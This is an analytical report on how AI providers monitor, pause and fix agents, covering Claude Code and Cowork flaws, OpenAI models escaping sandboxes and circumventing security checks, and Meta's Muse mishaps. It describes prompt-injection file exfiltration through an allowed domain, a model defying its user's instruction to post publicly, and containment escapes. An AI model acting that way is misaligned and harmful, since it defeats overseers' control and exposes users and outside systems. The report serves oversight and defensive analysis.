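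A single threshold for the attack success rate, fixed in August 2025, would not have worked well for long. If Anthropic had required a rate below 2% and kept using the November test, Opus 4.5 would have passed with 1.4%, even though stronger attacks later succeeded against it far more often. By 2026, attacks in Anthropic's original evaluation succeeded 0% of the time against its latest models, even without the extra safeguards, so that test could no longer distinguish a good release from a bad one. A provider therefore needs to base its threshold on recent attacks that it has not used in training, and to rerun the previous version on each new test.

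A limit on the attack success rate also has to specify the model and whether the rate is measured per attempt or per environment. In November, Anthropic emphasized Opus 4.5, but the extension's default model since October had been Haiku 4.5, whose rate was 2.4%. With safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but at least once in 3.9% of the environments. That release would meet a 1% limit measured per attempt but not one measured per environment.

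The acceptable attack success rate should fall as the number of users grows. If each user runs three sessions a day and 1 session in 10,000 contains an attack, an 11.2% success rate among 1,000 users would mean about one successful attack a month. A 1.4% rate among 3 million users would mean about 13 a day.

Even a well-designed limit on attack success would not cover faults in the extension itself. A provider could address those by refusing to add users or permissions while a serious security report is unresolved. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have expanded Claude in Chrome after Manifold's report until it had fixed the flaw or shown that it was not serious.

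## Claude Code and Cowork: faults found by users and outside researchers

Outsiders found the flaws in Anthropic's browser extension, which the company's tests of its models could not have revealed. They also found most of the published faults in two of its other agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, where it can read files, edit them and run commands. Cowork is built on the same foundations but does office work, such as sorting a downloads folder or turning screenshots of receipts into a list of expenses. Anthropic has published enough detail about both to show how most of the problems were found and roughly how long that took.

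### Approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files without asking but needed permission to write to them, run commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this workable because the average user was a developer who could understand what they were approving. Within weeks, however, it saw approval fatigue, with users paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Overall, users approved about 93% of requests.

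Anthropic quickly found this problem itself. But an approval rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful user might refuse every dangerous request, plus 7% of the others because they would rather do the job another way. A careless user might refuse 7% of requests at random without reading any. Both users approve about 93% of requests, but the careless user approves 93% of the dangerous ones and the careful user approves none of them.

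To tell these users apart, a provider could measure how long they look at each request before clicking, and whether that time shrinks during the session. It could also occasionally insert a test request that nobody should approve, with the action disabled so that approving it does no harm.

The approval rate can also change when the product changes, even if users are just as attentive as before. Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox in which Claude Code could read files and write inside the project folder without asking, but had no network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. Users had been refusing about 70 of every 1,000 requests. If the sandbox removed 840 that they would have approved, they would approve 90 of the remaining 160, or 56%. If it removed approved and refused requests in equal proportion, the rate would stay at 93%.

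Anthropic later gave Claude Code an auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, so Anthropic treats it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox.

### Baselines for normal use

To recognize unusual behavior in a new agent, a provider has to know what is usual. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) offers some baselines from Claude Code and from other companies' agents on Anthropic's developer platform. A turn here is the time from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

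| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| The same, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns interrupted by users with around 10 sessions | 5% |
| Turns interrupted by more experienced users | About 9% |
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by 1 turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025; over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
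| Actions on the developer platform that appear to have a person involved | 73% |
| Actions on the developer platform that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

Experienced users approve twice as many sessions in advance but interrupt nearly twice as often. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, though an interruption is not always a sign of trouble. People interrupted to add technical context or correct something in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had the help they needed in 7%. Some of the difference may also arise because people who dislike working this way are less likely to reach 750 sessions. As Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere, this kind of supervision works only if users are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent is going off course.

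The interruption rate could easily mislead a provider in the first weeks. If experienced users account for 20% of turns in the first week and 60% in the second, the overall rate rises from 5.8% to 7.4% even though the agent has not changed. The provider should therefore compare users with similar experience.

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months while the longest turns nearly doubled in length. Tracking only the median would miss this growth, which matters because long turns are when an agent does the most without anyone stepping in. The growth was smooth across model releases, so a provider that looked for changes only at launch could also have missed it.

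The 0.8% figure counts single actions, and a session can include many. If an agent took 200 actions per session and irreversible ones were spread evenly, it would average 1.6 of them per session. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers' emails. Anthropic can't calculate the rate per session because it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not check the classifications by reading the underlying data.

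### Code that ran before the user agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code prompts them to confirm that they trust the folder, because a folder copied from a stranger can contain settings that start other programs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code in a folder run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the folder's settings at startup, before showing the prompt. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code process the folder's settings only after the user had answered.

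Public advisories credit outsiders with finding such flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536*, published on October 3, 2025, credits a researcher who used HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099*, published on November 19, 2025, credits a different group with finding a flaw involving Yarn, a software package manager. In February 2026, after working with Anthropic on the fixes, Donenfeld and Vanunu described the findings of their security company, Check Point, in *Caught in the Hook*.

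Anthropic took 19 days, from September 3 to September 22, to patch one flaw that Check Point reported. It took 61 days, from October 28 to December 28, to patch another that could expose a developer's API key, the credential that gives a program access to a paid account. These are the best available dates, and they come from Check Point's timeline as relayed by Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles.

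The hostile code triggered no alert because it did not need the model to run. Permission requests appear when Claude tries to take an action, and classifiers examine what Claude reads or is about to do. This code could run while the program was still starting, so there was no request to approve and no text to classify. The approval data would have looked normal. A flaw that nobody has exploited yet is even harder to detect from usage, since there are no harmful sessions to count.

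An advisory in OSV (2026), a vulnerability database, describes another flaw in March 2026, after these fixes. The flaw let a folder put Claude Code into a permissive mode without showing the trust question, and it was also reported through HackerOne. After a second report of the same type, a provider should probably search its whole startup process for similar cases, because outsiders will otherwise find them one at a time.

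Claude Code updates itself for most users, but those who update manually stay exposed to a fault after its patch is released, until they install the new version. A provider can easily track this exposure by counting the sessions that still run an old version.

### Files that left Cowork by an approved route

Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only an approved list of internet addresses. The list includes Anthropic's service because Cowork needs it. But that service also stores files for any customer, including an attacker. If a user gave Cowork a document with hidden instructions, Claude could follow them and upload the user's other files to the attacker's account.

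Security researcher Johann Rehberger found and reported this weakness in the code-running feature of Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed. The dates below come from his own account, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, and from Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) and *Release notes* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2025 | Rehberger reports the weakness; the report is closed within an hour |
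| October 30 | Anthropic accepts that such reports are in scope |
| January 12, 2026 | Cowork opens to Max subscribers on macOS as a research preview |
| January 14 | The security company PromptArmor demonstrates the leak in Cowork |
| January 16 | Cowork opens to Pro subscribers |
| January 23 | Cowork opens to Team and Enterprise plans |
| February 10 | Cowork opens on Windows |
| April 9 | Cowork becomes generally available |
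| By May 30 | Anthropic has described its fix |

Anthropic has described the fix but has not said when it was made, and the release notes have no entry for it. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on January 16 that the company planned to update the virtual machine. On May 30, Willison (2026) commented on Anthropic's account of the fix. The fix therefore came between 2 and 136 days after PromptArmor's demonstration. The Pro expansion took place on the same day as Apostol's report, probably before the flaw was fixed.

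The monitoring failed because each safeguard lacked a piece of information. The network filter checked the destination address, which was on its list of allowed addresses. The upload looked like an ordinary customer's on Anthropic's servers. Cowork did not ask the user to approve the upload, so there was no refusal to record. The request came from one person's Cowork session but used somebody else's account, and this could be detected only from within the virtual machine.

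Anthropic therefore put the fix inside the machine, where a program now rejects any request to Anthropic's service that does not carry the session's credential. Rehberger had proposed much the same restriction in October, suggesting that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Acting on what an outsider had already found was the slowest part. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, which it later attributed to an error in its process. The distinction doesn't suit agents, since prompt injection makes a model misbehave so that an attacker can steal something. Cowork launched 79 days after the report and inherited the weakness. A provider could prevent this by checking, before each launch, for unresolved reports about every component the new product reuses.

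Anthropic warned Cowork's first users about prompt injection and advised them to take precautions. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* endorses Willison's objection that it is unfair to ask people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions. The objection seems right in this case, because PromptArmor hid the instructions in tiny white text, and the user would have had to recognize one bad upload among the commands Claude was running. A warning is more useful when people can follow it, for example by keeping tax records out of the folder Cowork can access.

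In May 2026, Anthropic moved vulnerability reports to its bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws (Anthropic, 2026). A bounty encourages more people to look for flaws, but it would not have helped with Rehberger's report, which arrived early and ended up in the wrong category.

### Six faults that made Claude worse

Anthropic has also published two postmortems about declines in the quality of Claude's work. The first, from September 2025, covered three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covered three product changes in March and April 2026 that affected Claude Code and Cowork. Quality affects an agent's safety because an agent that forgets why it started a task still has permission to edit the user's files.

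| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting corrupted output on one type of chip | August 25 | September 2 | 8 | Some Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 requests; no share given |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of words | About August 26 | About September 5 | About 10 | Some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests; no share given |
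| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Most users kept the new default; no share given |
| Claude repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | Sessions resumed after an hour idle; no share given |
| An instruction made Claude write too briefly | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | Three models in Claude Code; no share given |

The 2025 dates come from two sources that don't match exactly: Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). InfoQ reports that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and Anthropic added on September 12 that Opus 3 was also affected.

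Users noticed the 2025 faults first. By late August, developers were posting examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began. It later thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

Anthropic's internal checks missed these faults partly because the faults overlapped. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. One user might see stray characters while another got slightly worse code and a third had no trouble, so the complaints looked like normal variation. Anthropic promised to make its tests more sensitive and run them in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was more struck by the apparent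 lack of unit tests, which check one small component at a time.

Anthropic failed to prevent the faults of 2026 for three different reasons. In one case, its tests had shown that lowering the default reasoning level would make Claude slightly less capable, but it expected users to prefer faster replies. It was wrong, and users soon complained. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people left it unchanged. The company restored the old default after 34 days, having spent most of that time on other remedies. OpenAI, by comparison, began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update four days after the rollout started.

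The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff, but few of these involved a session left idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to detect, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

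The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between actions. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no problems. It discovered the drop in performance only while investigating the wider complaints, when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

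One user had already measured a decline from outside Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in her audit, and one person's sessions may not be typical. Still, counting how many files an agent reads before its first edit is a good measure for providers to copy, because it is easy and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the work was good.

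### What a canary would have caught

The corrupted output would have been the easiest of the six to catch. Some replies contained odd characters, which a simple program can count. A canary on the affected chips would probably have shown the rise within hours.

The routing fault shows why engineers need to break down their figures. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 70% of requests, but at only 60% of those sent to the wrong servers. If 1% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with an ordinary test at the 5% level, Anthropic would need more than 3 million requests in each group. If it compared misrouted requests with correctly routed ones instead, the difference would be 10 points, and about 350 requests in each group would be enough.

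Detecting the compiler bug would have required a similar comparison between types of hardware, preferably with the same questions sent to each. An ordinary canary release would not have helped if both groups used the same faulty program.

The same arithmetic shows why staff use did not reveal the effect of the shorter answers. If the 3% drop means a fall from 70% to 67%, a canary would need about 3,800 sessions in each group. A widely used product can collect these quickly, but results from a few hundred internal sessions would be mostly noise. Deciding which sessions succeeded is the hard part. A provider can ask users, or count how often they undo an edit or repeat a request.

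A canary could also have caught the lost reasoning if it ran long enough to include people who resumed a session after an hour away. Each deletion made the system reprocess text it would normally have cached, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits too soon. The extra processing is easy to measure, but engineers would have had to look at resumed sessions separately because ordinary ones would dilute the effect.

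The lower reasoning setting is different. A canary release would have shown faster replies and perhaps more complaints, but someone would still have had to decide which mattered more. For a change like this, the provider needs a quick way to hear from users and a date by which it will either defend the change or reverse it.

Finding the security flaws in Claude Code and Cowork took people who were trying to break the products. A comparison of two groups would have revealed the flaws only if someone was already exploiting them. Monitoring therefore requires a bug bounty and a team that can judge the reports quickly.

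User complaints were slow to reveal these faults, largely because they were hard to interpret. Labeling each complaint with the product version helps, as in any canary release, but for faults like these the label should also include the model, settings and server type. Anthropic credited people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

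After the April postmortem, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run broad tests on every change to its standing instructions. It also promised to release changes that might make Claude less capable gradually, after a waiting period. Gradual rollout seems the most valuable of these, since staff using the public version would still not have noticed the lost reasoning in most command-line sessions.

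### Limiting access instead of supervising

Anthropic mainly concluded from its security incidents that a provider should limit what an agent can reach before trying to influence how it behaves. People get tired of approving requests, and classifiers miss some bad actions. Hard limits, such as keeping passwords out of the sandbox so the agent can't leak them, work whether the problem comes from a careless user, a misbehaving model or an attacker.

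The strongest evidence for restricting the agent's environment comes from an exercise in which an employee pasted an attacker's prompt into Claude Code and the classifiers failed to stop the resulting theft of credentials. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing message.

The right limit also depends on who is supervising the agent. A developer can usually tell what a command will delete, but an office worker may not. For this reason, Anthropic gave Cowork a stricter boundary than Claude Code. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, so a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can cause a command to run outside. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine and had no component that could grant an exception. The user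 chooses which folders Cowork can access and can let it edit files without letting it delete them.

Hard limits are software and can fail, and the leak from Cowork went through one. Anthropic notes that the widely used components of its sandboxes held up, but the network filter it wrote itself did not. It now treats each approved address as permission to use everything available there. A provider should test its limits as thoroughly as its models and monitor attempts to cross them. Agents rarely try to reach a blocked address or use a stranger's account, so a log of such attempts would give reviewers far fewer false alarms than a classifier that reads every session.

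Isolation also causes problems. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine and kept only the running of code inside. The more serious problem is that the security software many companies use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company whose files leaked in January 2026 would have had little chance of noticing, because its security software could not detect the command that sent them and the upload went to an address that Cowork contacts all day.

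## OpenAI's long-running model, 2026: stopping and restarting

Anthropic fixed most of the faults in Claude Code and Cowork while people kept using them. In 2026, OpenAI gave its employees limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. After seeing behavior that its tests had missed, OpenAI stopped access and restored it only once it had rebuilt the safeguards.

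OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, is the fullest public account of such a pause. It doesn't give the date or length of the pause, but limited access had resumed several weeks before publication.

### What the model did

When OpenAI's earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

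In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training method. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its work.

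The model gave the contest's instructions, which were written in good faith for entrants, more weight than its user's instruction. Attackers use prompt injection to exploit much the same weakness.

In another case, the model was trying to solve a problem and found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to obtain them, and when a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both stated that it was doing this.

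A control that checks one action at a time can miss this, as it can miss a click farm, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

A model that keeps trying is also more likely to get past a restriction. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. A model that gives up after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time. A model can therefore pass a test designed for short tasks but fail on a longer one. For example, OpenAI would have recorded no breach if it had stopped the speedrun after 30 minutes.

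### Rebuilding the safeguards

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and tried to match the tests to real use in both type of task and session length. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behavior in real use, but it published no figures.

Tests built from incidents cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. A provider also has to keep some incidents out of training and save them for the final test, for the same reason it needs fresh attacks to test resistance to prompt injection.

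The company also trained the model further to remember instructions in long sessions, because it had found that its models were worse at this. An order to post only on Slack, for example, may be one line at the start of a session that later fills with code and error messages. The resulting model kept to its instructions for longer. But a model can remember an instruction and still disobey it, as Replit's agent did after a customer declared a code freeze.

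A new monitor reviews the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. Unlike Anthropic's summaries of computer use, which reviewers read afterwards, this monitor can step in in time to prevent some of the harm.

To help users make that decision, OpenAI made long sessions easier to inspect, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions. Users know the task best, but they also want the result and may resume sessions out of habit, just as Claude Code's users approved nearly every request. When the monitor flags that an agent may have left its permitted environment, the provider should probably alert someone outside the project as well as the user.

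### How much the replay proved

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity.

OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. If the safeguards had caught 18 of 20 unwanted actions, the measured recall would be 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even if they had caught all 20 of 20 serious actions, they could still miss up to about 15% of such actions, by the rule of three.

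The reconstruction was also imperfect. OpenAI could not rebuild every environment exactly, and a model may act differently each time it runs, so a replay without the original misbehavior might only mean that the model happened not to repeat it. Running each situation many times would help, but repeated replays of one incident are still evidence about only one kind of situation.

The low-severity label is harder to accept. OpenAI gives three examples of what the safeguards missed:

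- The model started a second coding session in a more permissive mode than the job required.
- When a resource it had been using disappeared, it explored its user's other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before running.

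The last two seem minor mainly because they failed. If the third command had run, it might have destroyed hours of work. Grading misses by their outcome partly measures luck, so a provider would do better to grade each one by what would have happened if the action had succeeded. It would also do better to use graders who did not build the safeguards.

OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks after access returned. Outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention without the number of sessions. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. Any such adjustment could lower recall, so a provider should repeat the replay each time.

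### The summer pause in training

OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. These pauses affected development, so customers did not lose a product. But agents can also act on the outside world during training and testing, and OpenAI published more about its rules for stopping them.

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

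OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, and did not monitor every research run in which a model used tools. Watching the long-running model closely did not protect against a different model in an unmonitored test.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for the latest models intended for release.

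The Hugging Face incident was one of two reasons for the pause. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already committed in that policy to pausing development at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. This fits with Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which reports that OpenAI had earlier attributed a pause in some of its work to Astra's abilities.

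During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring. It then resumed only part of the work. In August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run until smaller runs provided more evidence about the models' behavior. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety research to the new environments.

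The August announcement includes an unusually precise rule for stopping. If the monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

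### What prompted the September pause

On September 20, a research model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. The 30-minute rule probably applied to this alert, in which case the teams should have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

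OpenAI then paused training more widely, and news reports differ on why. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. TechSpot, citing OpenAI's incident report, links the pause to the September 20 escape. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* also focuses on the escape, which showed that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident were not enough.

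The escape explains the pause better than the government-website incidents do. OpenAI cites the escape in its own report, and the incidents were already months old when they were disclosed. The announcement came only a few hours after the disclosures, so they may still have influenced its timing or how much work the pause covered.

The start date is less certain. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days, from September 20 to October 1. KQED's report implies that OpenAI decided on the wider pause only on September 25. If so, most of the work stopped for about six days, and the earlier date may refer to the run that escaped.

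### The conditions for resuming

OpenAI said publicly that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company can check whether it is confident. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had to validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing before restarting. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and instead planned a new run with better alignment.

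OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

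Finding flaws shows that the search was worthwhile, but not how many flaws remain. A stronger condition for restarting would be that testers search for a set period and find nothing serious.

Outside verification was also incomplete. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that, as of late October, the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

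During the pause, OpenAI proposed a more demanding approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, even if nothing had gone wrong. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI regards that as an aspiration for now.

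### Stopping a research job in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later, in November, describes a faster way to stop research jobs. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. A central system called Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. For frontier research jobs, the output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

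If this had worked on September 20, and the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a stop at once, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the escape. It lasted nearly three hours. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so a provider also has to decide in advance who can give it and on what evidence.

A 35-second stop is too slow to prevent some accidents, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds. Cutting off a model's output also may not stop a program that the agent has already started elsewhere. The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, not to customers' sessions.

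### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, while training was still paused, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose not to release the model.

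The long-running model had raised the same problem months earlier, when only employees had access. In that case, OpenAI acted before any customer could use the model. Jain's quoted statement includes no figure for the threshold or the model's result, so other providers can learn little from it about where to set their own.

### The evidence behind each stop

| What OpenAI stopped | Evidence | Number of events | Severity | Condition for resuming |
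|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' access to the long-running model | The model exceeded its instructions and permitted environment | Two described in detail; total unpublished | Work posted publicly; an attempt to obtain private solutions | New safeguards and a replay with no misses that OpenAI judged serious |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, summer | The Hugging Face intrusion and preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability | One intrusion, plus test evidence | Outside systems compromised; a possible "Critical" capability | Stronger environments, simulated attacks and wider monitoring |
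| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | A model reached the internet from a restricted environment | One escape | Limited access; a question sent to a chatbot | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns about unauthorized behavior | No figure given | Not specified | Meeting OpenAI's safety bar |

OpenAI did not present any of these stops as the result of a statistical test. A single escape was enough to prompt the September stop, even though the known consequences were small. That makes sense for a boundary that should never fail, because one breach proves it has a hole, and the next model to get through may do more damage. Wald's test is better suited to faults that a provider will tolerate at some low rate.

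The conditions for resuming are less satisfactory, because OpenAI published most of them after the work had restarted and none has a numerical threshold. A provider that writes its conditions before or during a pause is less likely to relax them when staff become impatient to resume.

### Did gradual deployment work?

OpenAI concludes that pausing the long-running model reinforced the value of deploying models gradually. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and that limited access let it find and fix the faults before more people could use the model. A public launch would probably have produced many more such incidents, in places where OpenAI had less information and control.

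The effects had already spread outside OpenAI. OpenAI quickly closed the speedrun submission, but several other entrants had seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the contest.

This did little harm, and the other entrants presumably benefited. But OpenAI could not make them forget the method, and if the submission had contained a customer's data, closing it would not have undone the leak either. Another internal OpenAI model did publish a researcher's GitHub access token, according to TechSpot.

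An agent with few users can still affect many people. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

The speedrun incident is also weaker evidence for gradual deployment than it first appears, because it happened during an internal evaluation rather than in an employee's everyday work. It shows the value of watching a model on long, open-ended tasks, which a provider can do before giving anyone access. OpenAI could have run the contest on machines with no internet connection, as it now requires for frontier training.

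Isolated tests can't fully replace employee access, because some faults may appear only when a model is connected to all the systems it can reach in internal use. According to 日本時事新聞, these include the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI now requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A provider could also divide internal use into stages, letting the agent first read from these systems, then write to them, and finally publish outside the company.

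## Meta's Muse, autumn 2026: early warnings during fast growth

OpenAI paused its long-running model while only employees had access to it. The public was already using Muse, Meta's personal agent, when Meta employees began reporting odd behavior in it. People downloaded Muse more than 10 million times in its first ten weeks, an average of about 140,000 times a day.

Meta's September 8 launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), calls the agent secure and private and says that it "proactively helps people", meaning it can make suggestions without being asked. Muse can also send emails and shop. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that access opened first to iPhone and Android users in the US. Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, and a second agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval.

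A public complaint came within three weeks. Matt Robb had used Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and that Robb didn't realize anyone was coming. Meta began investigating, but it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used an approval it already had.

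### What employees reported

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, November 18, 2026) described more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters had reviewed. Many came from a feedback group where Meta employees flag problems to the team building Muse.

Some employees received messages that seemed meant for other people, about a childcare request they had not made or products they had not ordered. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table, and the employee wrote that this was "not my conversation". The employees suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts. Nobody has shown publicly that another user was discussing a coffee table. Muse handles second-hand sales, so the conversation could easily have been real, but the model could just as easily have invented it.

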